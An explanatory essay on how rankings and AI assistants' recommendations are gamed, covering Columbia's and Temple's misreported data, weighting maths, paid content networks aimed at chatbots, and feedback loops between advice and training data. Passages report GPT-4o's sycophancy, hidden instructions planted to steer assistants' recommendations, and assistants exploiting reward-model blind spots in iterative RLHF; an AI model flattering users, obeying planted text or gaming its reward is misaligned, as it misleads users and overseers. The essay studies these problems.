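Columbia University climbed from 18th in the U.S. News ranking in 1988 to 2nd in the 2022 edition. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the figures behind the rise. To estimate class sizes, he compiled enrolments from the university's public course directory. He couldn't tell which graduate-level courses had undergraduates in them, so he did the calculation twice, once without the uncertain courses and once with all of them. The true figure should lie between the two results.

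| Measure | Weight in the formula | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | Part of 8% | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | Part of 8% | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most about 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |

The last figure came from Columbia's own reports to the government, which listed 1,662 part-time faculty outside medicine. The university had told U.S. News there were 173. All the discrepancies Thaddeus found were in Columbia's favour.

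Columbia later acknowledged overstating its number of small classes and of full-time professors with doctorates, and it fell from 2nd to 18th in the U.S. News ranking. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Columbia University drops in rankings after correcting inaccurate data* attributes the fall to the corrected data. But U.S. News had also replaced the university's figures with data from other public sources, so the 16-place drop doesn't measure the effect of the misreporting alone.

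Former students sued, and Columbia agreed to pay $9 million if a judge approved, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit* (2025). The settlement covered about 22,000 people, who would get about $273 each if they all applied, TaxProf Blog (2025) reported. Neither the settlement nor the university's statement of regret shows that anyone deliberately falsified the figures.

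Moshe Porat, dean of Temple University's business school in Philadelphia until 2018, was convicted of fraud. He had conspired with two colleagues to send U.S. News false information about the school's online and part-time MBA programmes, including how many students had taken the GMAT (a business school admission test), how much work experience they had, and how many studied part-time. The online programme ranked first in the country four years in a row, and the part-time one rose from 53rd to 7th in three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison* gives his sentence as 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors said that enrolment grew dramatically and brought in millions of dollars a year in extra tuition, but they did not separate the effect of the rankings from other causes.

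### Choosing the weights after seeing the data

Morse said in 2015 that U.S. News had stopped disclosing some details because schools were using them to game the ranking. Thaddeus noted, for example, that the magazine kept secret how much each range of class sizes counted.

In January 2023, Morse reportedly told law schools that U.S. News did not commit to a mathematical model until it had their data. Ian Ayres, an economist and Yale law professor who attended the presentation, gave this account in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *WSJ*. Ayres said the team then ran simulations with different weights and looked at the results before choosing a final method.

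Choosing the weights after schools submit their data makes gaming harder for the schools, because they can't tailor their data to weights that nobody has chosen yet. But it also lets the ranker manipulate the result. Suppose school A scores 90 for reputation and 70 for placement, while school B scores 75 and 85. If reputation has weight w and placement has 1 − w, A's total is 70 + 20w and B's is 85 − 10w, so A wins when w exceeds 0.5. A ranker who chooses between 0.45 and 0.55 after seeing these scores knows that 0.45 puts B first and 0.55 puts A first, and so can choose based on which school they want to win rather than how much reputation matters.

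Ayres objected that U.S. News could choose its weights after seeing the data, whereas social scientists specify their methods in advance so that nobody can work backwards from a preferred result. The practice could have an innocent explanation, since anyone designing a formula would want to check that it doesn't produce absurd results, and Ayres's account does not show that U.S. News favoured any school. But readers can't check whether it did, which is a good reason to trust the ranking less. U.S. News could avoid much of the problem by giving its weights to an outsider before collecting data and publishing them afterwards.

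### When real improvement pays more than a trick

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a person or institution divides a fixed amount of effort between activities. The evaluator can see the measures that the effort raises, but not the effort itself. Suppose a month spent on a trick adds 5 points to one measure, while a month of real improvement adds 2 points to each of four measures.

| What the evaluator uses | Gain from the trick | Gain from real improvement |
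|---|---|---|
| Only the measure that the trick raises | 5 | 2 |
| The average of all four measures | 5/4 = 1.25 | 2 |

When the score is a single measure, a trick can raise it more than improvement does. Averaging the four measures reverses this, and the weights don't have to be equal. If they add up to 1, improvement always adds 2 points to the score, while a trick on a measure with weight w adds 5w. Improvement therefore adds more as long as every weight is below 0.4.

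In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to a student's test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to both. Studying raises either score more slowly, but if points accumulate at a steady rate, a teacher can still make it the best use of time by giving the test between a third and two thirds of the grade and the homework the rest. If cheating and copying each added 5 points, no weights would work, because each weight would have to be at most 0.4 and the two must add up to 1.

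They also proved that a weighted sum works as well for this purpose as any more complicated formula that never penalises a higher score. If no set of weights makes studying worthwhile, the teacher needs different measures, such as an exam that is harder to cheat in.

Averaging protects against tricks that raise one measure at a time, but it protects much less against someone who can misreport several at once.

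The model also suggests that relying heavily on one measure is risky for an assistant. Customer ratings guided most AI models in Cherep and colleagues' mock shop, and sellers can inflate such ratings by paying for reviews. An assistant that also considered return rates and independent tests would give sellers more reason to improve their products.

### Aiming at one evaluator among many

If everyone uses the same algorithm, everyone who wants to game it has the same target. Hedden and Raghavan argue that using many separate evaluators can invite gaming too, because a candidate may need to impress only one of them.

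Suppose four employers each use a different one of the four measures, and an applicant is 4 points short of the pass mark at all of them. A month spent on the trick gets her a job at one employer, while a month of real improvement leaves her 2 points short at all four. If she had started only 2 points short, improvement would have earned her four offers and the trick only one. Separate evaluators therefore encourage gaming most among people who are further from passing.

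Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the separate algorithms into one that averages their scores, which makes improvement worth 2 points again and the trick worth 1.25. The result is a monoculture, but it is harder to game than the separate algorithms were. Competition between AI assistants does not solve the problem, since a seller can target whichever assistant most of its customers use.

### Getting into an assistant's answers

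Times Higher Education's *AI visibility key as students turn to ChatGPT for college searches* (2026) reported that college leaders were looking for ways to get chatbots to include their institutions. Companies want the same thing, and an industry has grown to help them. It mainly sells generative engine optimization, which means changing web content so that assistants that search the web are more likely to cite or recommend it.

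Some changes that institutions and sellers make to suit a known weighting are real improvements. A college that publishes clear, current information about its costs helps applicants as well as AI assistants. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that the best-supported advice is to publish relevant, verifiable and well-organised pages.

The industry often promises visibility gains of "up to 40%". Martinez traces the figure to a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, who took the top five Google results for each query, changed one of them and gave all five to GPT-3.5. The most effective change, adding quotations, raised a page's share of the answer, with earlier text counting for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%. This is a relative gain of 41%, but only for a page the model had already received. The experiment did not test whether an assistant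 would find the page or whether anyone would click on it.

Later studies in Martinez's review were less encouraging for the industry. Puerto and colleagues tested 54 combinations of technique and subject area, and only three brought a significant gain. The gains shrank as more competitors used the same techniques. Kim and colleagues included the search stage and found that rewriting the text of pages reduced their final citations by about 6%, because the new versions did worse in the search. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Humanity's Last Choice* that benchmarks allow different kinds of edits, so one technique may beat another only because it had more freedom to change the page.

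Martinez also describes Sharma's study of 112 startups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name, but brought them up in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about what to use. An assistant could likewise describe a little-known college accurately to anyone who asks about it, but never suggest it.

There is little evidence about actual visitors. In one case that Martinez reviews, a website optimised some of its pages, and its total referrals from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold. Referrals to the pages it had not optimised rose 3.5-fold, so much of the increase probably came from ChatGPT's growth.

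### What one paid network achieved

The most detailed measurement of paid promotion comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor. They then looked at the accounts that published the articles and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms, which had published about 466,000 apparent promotions, mostly for ordinary goods and services. On the platform they studied most closely, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles can't have depended on regular human readers.

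In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants the kinds of questions buyers ask. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that could be retrieved. Counting every page that names the relevant client raises the share to 20%, though some of those pages are genuine coverage.

A second test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the articles, so the 52% doesn't show that the campaigns worked. Clients that published more were no more likely to appear. The product category mattered much more: clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories and at most 17% in four. The tests of ChatGPT and Gemini used older models, so they are a poor guide to the current versions.

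The assistants did not simply repeat the network's claims. Of 25 answers about whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, 19 mentioned that regulators had penalised it. The network's articles called one bicycle maker the "king" of its market. Baidu's assistant repeated this in two of three runs, while Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the claim to commercial promotion. By contrast, a Chinese television broadcast in March 2026 showed a paid service getting major assistants to recommend an invented product within days. An unknown product may be easier to promote because no independent information contradicts the advertising.

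### Paid placement and developers' responses

A company can pay an assistant's developer to promote its product, in which case the developer knows about the payment and can label the result as advertising. The experiment with sponsored books showed that assistants instructed to promote a product can change what people choose. If the company instead pays a vendor to publish favourable articles, the assistant may cite them as independent evidence, and both the user and the developer may be unaware of the payment. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this undisclosed influence as one of the main risks of the industry. It also cites a Microsoft report of hidden instructions designed to make assistants recommend particular companies.

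Google clarified on May 15, 2026, that its existing spam rules cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine, according to PPC Land (2026).

Enforcement is difficult because promoters can change their style. Ranked lists of products made up 50% of the network's promotions on its main platform in December 2025. After the March broadcast criticised these lists, their share fell to 18% in September 2026, while other formats grew. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for coordination between accounts instead of judging each article separately. Martinez warns that overly strict filters could penalise small publishers that honestly describe their own products. A small college's website is also promotional, but it may be the only detailed source about the college.

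### Whether hidden weights make gaming harder

Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy is a reliable defence. People can learn about a hidden rule by watching its decisions, and those with inside knowledge gain an advantage over everyone else. U.S. News keeps some details of its ranking secret, but Spivey Consulting's *How does U.S. News actually rank law schools?* finds enough hints in what the company publishes to replicate the ranking fairly accurately.

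In the earlier example, suppose the assistant relies on one of the four measures and nobody outside knows which. A college that guesses has a one in four chance of aiming its trick at the right measure, so it gains 1.25 points on average, compared with 2 from real improvement. Secrecy then gives the college the same incentive to improve as averaging would. But secrecy is also unfair, because a rival that discovers the right measure gains 5 points from the trick. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully know the rule that scores them.

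Testing whether a change has made an assistant recommend something more often takes many questions. Suppose a college appears in half of an assistant's answers and wants to know whether a new web page has helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points, it needs almost 400 answers from before the change and as many from after it. For a rise of 3 points, about what rewritten product descriptions achieved with Claude in the shopping experiment, it needs more than 4,000 each time. Many colleges could afford to do this once. Repeating it for every assistant, subject and model update would cost far more, which favours large institutions and specialist firms. Wen, Zhang and colleagues describe firms that already query live assistants repeatedly to track how often their clients appear.

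Changing the weights may deter gaming more than hiding them does. If updates make a trick work only part of the time, it beats real improvement only if it works more than 40% of the time. Updates can also quickly make expensive knowledge about an assistant out of date, as the Gemini update in the shopping experiment would have done, but they can hurt honest sellers too.

Hidden, shifting weights therefore probably discourage narrow tricks but give an advantage to organisations that can afford to keep testing. That advantage may be smaller than vendors claim, since publishing more articles did not make the Chinese network's clients appear in more answers.

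Keeping the weights secret or changing them often does little to stop false information. A college that overstates its graduation rate will look better under any weighting that counts graduation, even if it doesn't know the weight. Checking the data is more effective, but it requires a second source. Thaddeus could show that Columbia's count of part-time faculty was suspect because the university had given the government a different number.

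## How advice, preferences and training data feed back on one another

The text used to train later assistants may include pages that colleges and sellers write to suit today's assistants, and reviews and forum posts by people who followed an assistant's advice. If an assistant favours professional growth over family, and its users start to choose and write accordingly, a later model could learn the same leaning from what they write and pass it on to its own users. Researchers have observed some steps in this process but only assumed others.

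### Which links researchers have observed

It is well documented that AI advice influences people, though mostly over short periods. In experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, observed a fuller loop in which AI systems amplified human biases and then made the people who interacted with them more biased than interacting with other people did. Advice can also affect people who never asked for it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-generated peer reviews already influence the criteria applied to all scientific papers, including those written without AI.

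Users' ratings also feed into training. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Paid raters may pass on a model's influence too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment, 410 people labelled text on subjective questions. Those who saw a model's suggestions often accepted them, which moved the distribution of labels towards the model's suggestions. A developer that trained on such labels would partly be training on its own model's output.

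Text is the largest channel for this feedback. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was 11.6% on the most central websites and 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses. How much of this text a model is trained on depends on which pages its developer selects. Some of it, such as a page about roofing, also contains little about how to weigh a salary against time with family.

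The remaining links are assumptions. A student who picks a college on an assistant's advice leaves little for a developer to train on, unless the student describes the choice online or in a chat. And no study seems to have traced a change in an assistant's default weighting to training data that earlier assistants influenced. One experiment suggests that a preference might pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers, and a second model trained only on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so it may not happen when developers train a whole model.

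### A loop with two numbers

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows what the outcome depends on. In each round, a user's weight on growth moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the model's weight and a fraction *g* of the way back towards the user's own baseline, which reflects their upbringing, friends and experience:

new weight = old weight + a × (model's weight − old weight) + g × (baseline − old weight)

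If the model's weight never changes, each user's weight ends up *a*/(*a* + *g*) of the way from their baseline to the model's weight. The table shows the results when *a* is 0.05.

| Pull back to baseline (g) | Spread of users' weights after 20 rounds | Spread in the end | How far the average moves towards the model in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% of original | 0% | All the way |
| 0.01 | 41% | 17% | 83% |
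| 0.05 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

In the earlier example of two jobs, the assistant's weight was 0.6 and 44% of people chose job A when left to themselves. If *g* is 0, everyone chooses A after 51 rounds, even if they decide for themselves each time. The shift in their weights remains permanently after the assistant disappears. If *g* is 0.2, A's share rises only to 46%, and about half of the shift in weights is gone three rounds after the assistant disappears.

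The shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured faded within minutes, which suggests a large *g*. However, a small part of an effect might never fade. Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% of the effect months after their persuasion experiment. Suppose each conversation closes 5% of the gap between the user's weights and the model's, and 14% of that movement is permanent. The permanent part alone would halve the spread of users' weights after about 100 conversations. Nobody has measured whether lasting effects add up across conversations, and a model's unintended leaning may not have any.

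### When the model learns from its users

The illustration's arithmetic matches the simplest case in a July 2026 mathematical model of writing style. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen) represents each writer's style as a set of frequencies for words and constructions. Writers settle on a weighted average of their preferred style and the LLM's, with weight λ on the LLM's. In the two-number loop, λ is a/(a + g). If all writers conform equally, the differences between them shrink to 1 − λ of their original size.

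Thejaswi and colleagues then let the model retrain on what its users write. If all users conform equally, the differences between them still shrink to 1 − λ of their original size, but the model loses its original style and moves to the average of what users prefer. In the two-job example with λ at 0.2, the assistant's weight would drift from 0.6 to 0.5, the users' own average, and job A's share would end at 43%. Retraining would therefore remove the assistant's tilt but leave users more alike than they were. People who write more would count for more in that average, so the model could still end up closer to heavy users than to everyone else.

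Personalisation preserves more of the differences. Let ρ be the share of each model's new training signal that comes from its own user, with the rest coming from everyone. The differences that remain are then

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

When authors conform strongly (λ = 0.8), they keep 20% of their original differences with no personalisation (ρ = 0), 33% when ρ is 0.5, 71% when ρ is 0.9, and all of them when ρ is 1. Moderate personalisation therefore does little to preserve those differences. A simulation of 100 authors gave similar results, with final diversity about three times as high under full personalisation as under none.

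Thejaswi and colleagues also consider why writers conform. Each gains clarity by using the standard style but makes it harder for others to stand out, so writers who consider only their own interests may conform more than is best for the group. If nobody values distinctiveness, this harm disappears and a common style is simply useful. Shared value weightings may still do harm in that case, because people who all want the same few jobs must compete for them even if none of them cares about being different.

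This model learns an average of what users write, but preference training reinforces the outputs people prefer. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the model retrains on those picks, and users' tastes drift towards what it produces. They proved that if the model trains only on those picks, an option with a large enough head start takes over completely, so which option wins depends on where the loop began.

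In a test with an image generator and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But when 90% of each round's training data came from an outside collection with equal numbers of ten kinds of image, the proportions stayed close to equal in both cases.

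Wei and colleagues also proved that enough outside data leads to a single outcome regardless of the starting point, but their proof uses a very conservative threshold. With the image experiment's settings, the proof applies only if users' picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The reassuring result at 10% comes from the experiment, which had no human users. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to raters who disagree, and also finds that the loop settles when outside data are mixed in.

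A developer's reward model can also be part of this loop. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) showed that when a developer repeatedly retrains the reward model on the assistant's answers, the assistant can exploit the reward model's blind spots. The feedback on those answers then reinforces the errors. They also found a way to prevent this and tested it on a small Llama model.

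### Stable does not mean good

A feedback loop may settle without having found the right answer. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

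Suppose a developer trains the assistant to recommend whichever of the two jobs most users take, and 30% of users follow its advice. If it recommends A, 61% take A, but if it recommends B, only 31% do. Retraining would therefore preserve either recommendation, even though B suits more people by their own weights. It would correct a recommendation of A only if fewer than 10% of users followed it, because A would then remain the minority choice.

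Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Under related conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In one version, the model has a single setting θ, the world responds with z = 0.75θ, and the loss, which the developer wants to minimize, is θ²/2 − θz. Each retraining sets θ equal to the latest z, the best fit to the previous round's data, so θ falls from 1 to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually toward 0. As it does, the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, and eventually toward 0.

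### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The best-known attempt to study the whole loop is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people and AI models could repeat each other's beliefs until a population becomes confident of something false. In its mathematical model, users try to estimate an unknown quantity and take a new, imperfect measurement each round. An AI pools their beliefs and broadcasts the result, which users combine with their own measurements. Users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs.

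Let λ₁ be how far the AI trusts each user's stated confidence, λ₂ how far each user trusts the AI's, and N − 1 the number of users. False beliefs lock in when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.2, one unit of confidence from each user gives the AI 20 units, and each user gets 4 units back. Old evidence keeps multiplying while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the earliest errors dominate. If both trust levels are 0.05, each user gets only a quarter of a unit back, so the feedback fades and beliefs approach the truth.

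Having millions of users may not make the condition for lock-in easy to meet, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to trust each voice less in a larger group. If the AI averaged 100 users' reports instead of adding them up, the weight it gives each report, λ₁, would be 1/100, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also proves only that beliefs settle somewhere other than the exact truth, and they could still settle very close to it.

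The researchers next simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people held opinions from a Reddit debate forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. But the simulated people were told to consult the authority and update their views, and they received no new outside evidence. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but not how likely it is among real people.

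Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on those related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch containing both:

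diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

In a tree of a million concepts, diversity would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 1,000 concepts. On this measure, diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend bent downwards at all three of the switches to a new model version that the researchers could study, although the result for the last GPT-3.5 version did not hold on several other measures.

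They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other differences. All six measures fell with each version update, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Judging by the coefficients and variances, three of the four measures of value-related concepts, including those two, fell by about 0.11 standard deviations per update, while the fourth barely changed.

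Other things could explain these results. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract different questions, whether or not its developer trained it on users' conversations. Other events may have coincided with a switch, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity dropped and call the evidence preliminary. Their measure also records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so it could miss disagreement between two users who both ask about religion.

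Unlike the beliefs in this model, value weightings have no true answer, so new measurements of the world can't correct a weighting that many people share. But someone who takes job A and misses her family can discover that the advice was wrong for her, even if many others followed it. Double counting could still matter if people treat an assistant's leaning as independent evidence of what sensible people want.

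### What pushes back

Users revise their opinions of advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated answers from ChatGPT-style assistants, then rated them again about two days later. Some changed their ratings after trying the advice, and others after consulting different models or people. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people use a model less after noticing its errors. But people may need years to recognise a poor choice of career, compared with hours for a failed recipe.

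Developers also intervene. After the GPT-4o update made the model too eager to please, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Competition between assistants with different default weights helps only partly. If people divided their time equally between assistants with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two together would still pull everyone towards 0.5. Institutions can respond too, as the freight carriers did when they filled up and raised their prices. But they can also prolong an accidental lead, as happened when a ranking influenced reputation surveys.

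The best long-run evidence is about words rather than values. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from 44 years of a leading conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve", a word that ChatGPT overused, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Vocabulary as a whole became more varied. From 2021 to 2025, the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper was slightly above its usual range, but it returned to that range in 2026. The rise began before authors had ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it, and only one year of data shows the return.

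Publicity may partly explain why use of "delve" fell while use of "underscore" rose. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" began to decline in preprint abstracts around early 2024, when researchers identified it as a sign of AI writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) also found "delve" falling and "underscore" rising in 2025, but notes that developers may have changed their models. If writers did drop "delve" out of embarrassment, users may find it harder to stop following a model's default weighting, because they rarely see the advice that others receive.

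## Ways to keep one weighting from dominating

Developers, publishers and regulators are better placed than individual users to correct a leaning found in the advice many people get. They can make an assistant less likely to apply its own weighting when users haven't said what matters to them, or make it less likely that everyone gets the same answer. Every remedy has drawbacks, and one that suits choosing a film may be wrong for choosing a college.

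### Asking users what matters to them

The most direct remedy is for the assistant to ask users about their priorities before advising them. In the example of the two job offers, where the assistant recommends job A to everyone, one accurate question about family would gain each user who follows the advice about 1.4 points on average, which easily justifies a few seconds of typing. For a choice of toothpaste, answering a question might take more effort than the better choice is worth.

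*When to Ask a Question* (2026) mathematically models this trade-off for an assistant that can ask users about their preferences but burdens them by asking. The model treats that burden as the same for everyone, but in practice it varies with a person's circumstances and with how specific the question is. An assistant that asked only when a request looked unusual would also put most of its questions to people with unusual priorities.

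Asking helps only if the assistant asks the right questions and uses the answers. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested both. In its main question-answering task, a simulated user had one to three hidden preferences and a request, such as restaurant suggestions for a trip to Mumbai. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, one at a time, and drafted a full answer after each reply. A judge checked each draft, and the conversation ended as soon as a draft met every preference. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. The four assistants were small models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

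Success ranged from 32% to 98% across the whole benchmark and depended heavily on the subject. With three hidden preferences, every assistant succeeded in about 90% of medical conversations but in only 20 to 50% of shopping ones. The order of questions mattered too. GPT-4o-mini's third question, about dietary restrictions, revealed that the visitor to Mumbai avoided spicy food. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions of India, the dishes of one region and festivals, and discovered the preference only with its fifth question. Assistants also didn't always use the preferences they found. The most common mistakes were neglecting a preference later in the conversation and applying it only partly in the answer.

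Real conversations are harder in some ways. The simulated users knew what they wanted, answered truthfully and never changed their minds. The judge also ended the conversation at the first good draft, whereas a real assistant has to decide for itself when it has asked enough questions.

Many real users also have no settled preference to reveal. Few people can say how firm a mattress they like until they have tried several. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tests newer models on this problem in a shopping benchmark. GPT-5.2 was 57.0% accurate when clarifying questions could bring out every preference, but only 27.7% accurate when some preferences required other kinds of help.

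Showing people concrete options can help. In a preliminary user study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), people favoured questions about attributes early in a conversation and questions about particular items later, once their preferences were clearer. Only 21% thought questions about attributes were enough in every situation. An assistant could therefore ask a student about cost and distance first, then describe two contrasting colleges and ask which appeals more. But if it always picks famous colleges, it may never learn that the student would prefer a small local one.

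An answer can also reflect a passing mood. Someone whose usual weight on growth is 0.5 should take job B, but just after an exciting interview they might say 0.6, and an assistant that used that number would recommend A. Rahman and colleagues found that the conversation itself can cause such a shift, even though they opened every conversation with the same message to keep the assistants from simply agreeing with a participant's first inclination. Most tests of assistants would miss this problem because they keep preferences fixed, but *AcCoRD* (2026) introduces a benchmark that lets them change. For a major decision, an assistant could ask about priorities before discussing the options, then ask again a few days later.

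Clarifying questions can also make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has problems, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026). An assistant can reduce this risk by listing the assumptions it is still making.

### Showing the weights and letting users change them

An assistant that asks good questions may still weigh the answers in a way the user can't inspect. Stake's Law School Ranking Game avoided this by letting applicants set the weights themselves. Espeland and Sauder recommended such tools in Contexts' *Rating the Rankings*, and suggested that accrediting bodies or foundations sponsor them to build trust. Students would get a list that suited them, and might also see how easily small changes in the criteria reorder a ranking. Schools could promote the weights that best reflected their own missions. This would help unusual schools explain themselves,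 but would also let almost any school advertise a list on which it does well.

Letting users adjust the weights helps only those who do so. If a third of the users who follow the assistant in the job example set their own weights and the rest keep the default of 0.6, Job A's share falls from 61% to 56%, still well above the 44% who would choose it unaided.

Some people may not have stable weights to enter. Stake (1993) imagined a buyer comparing three cars, one that handles best, one that is very comfortable and one that is very roomy. Each seems best when the buyer thinks about its main strength.

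An assistant can ask less of people by showing them what would change its recommendation. Suppose two hotel rooms are identical except that one has a harbour view and costs HK$300 more. The assistant can say that the more expensive room is better for anyone who would pay more than HK$300 for the view. Gemini 3.1 Pro valued the view at slightly less than HK$300, so it would usually have chosen the cheaper room, but a user who sees the threshold can decide for themselves.

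When the options differ in several ways, the assistant can calculate how much weight would have to move to a consideration on which the losing option is better:

share of weight to move = lead / (lead + losing option's advantage on that consideration)

Job A leads 6.6 to 6.2, a gap of 0.4 points, and job B is 5 points better for closeness to family. The share is 0.4/5.4, or 7.4%. Taking 7.4% of every consideration's weight and giving the total to family raises family's weight from 0.4 to 0.444 and ties the two jobs. A is therefore the better job unless closeness to family matters at least 80% as much as growth. From this, the user can see that the decision was close and what would change it.

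Plain words may suit most people better than sliders. *From Weights to Words* (2026) covers how to express a model's inferences about someone's preferences in language that the person can edit. It includes a prompt, which the researchers did not use in their deployed studies, for generating considerations on which real people want opposite things and rejecting any where one side is simply better. This is a sensible rule for any adjustable ranking, since a slider for college quality, for example, would be useless when everyone wants a good college.

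### Whether the stated weights are the real ones

A displayed weight is useful only if the model applies it. An auditor could ask a model for its weights, give it a few hundred choices like the hotel rooms, and compare the stated weights with the trade-offs its choices imply.

Some results suggest that a model's stated weights would often differ from its actual ones. In the mock store built by Allouah and colleagues, telling models to ignore a product's position barely reduced the effect of position. The assistants that Tsaknakis and colleagues tested often acknowledged a preference but applied it only partly. Neither experiment directly compared stated weights with actual ones, but both are reasons to check a model's description of its own reasoning.

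A developer could avoid the problem by having ordinary software multiply the scores by the user's weights and add them up. But the model would still have to supply the scores, and these can reintroduce its own leaning. If it rates the two jobs 3 and 8 for closeness to family, family has more influence than if it rates them 5 and 7, even though the displayed weight is the same.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters, but they do not have to publish exact weights. Very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. That protects privacy, but it could make results more uniform, because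 a system without a user profile relies on its defaults.

It is less clear which AI assistants these rules cover. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it public at their request, which describes a marketplace or a social network better than a private conversation with a chatbot. A shopping assistant built into a marketplace is more likely to be covered, and an assistant that searches the web may count as a search engine. Full disclosure would also make it easier for sellers to game the weights.

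### Several rankings instead of one

If several rankings use different formulas, no single weighting determines a school's reputation. Sauder and Espeland compared law schools, which had one dominant ranking, with business schools, which had five or six influential ones. Among the business school rankings, the Wall Street Journal used only surveys of employers, the Financial Times gave graduates' salaries the most weight, and Business Week relied heavily on surveys of students and recruiters.

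The 30 business school administrators they interviewed still described moving money to suit the rankings, and gaming continued. But small changes in rank mattered less, schools had more control over their reputations, and outsiders were somewhat more sceptical of the results. The University of Pittsburgh's business school ranked 46th in a regional Wall Street Journal list and 73rd in The Economist's, according to the university's newspaper, University Times. A regional list does not cover the same schools as a general one, so the gap exaggerates the disagreement. Still, results like these make it hard for a trustee to say exactly where a school stands.

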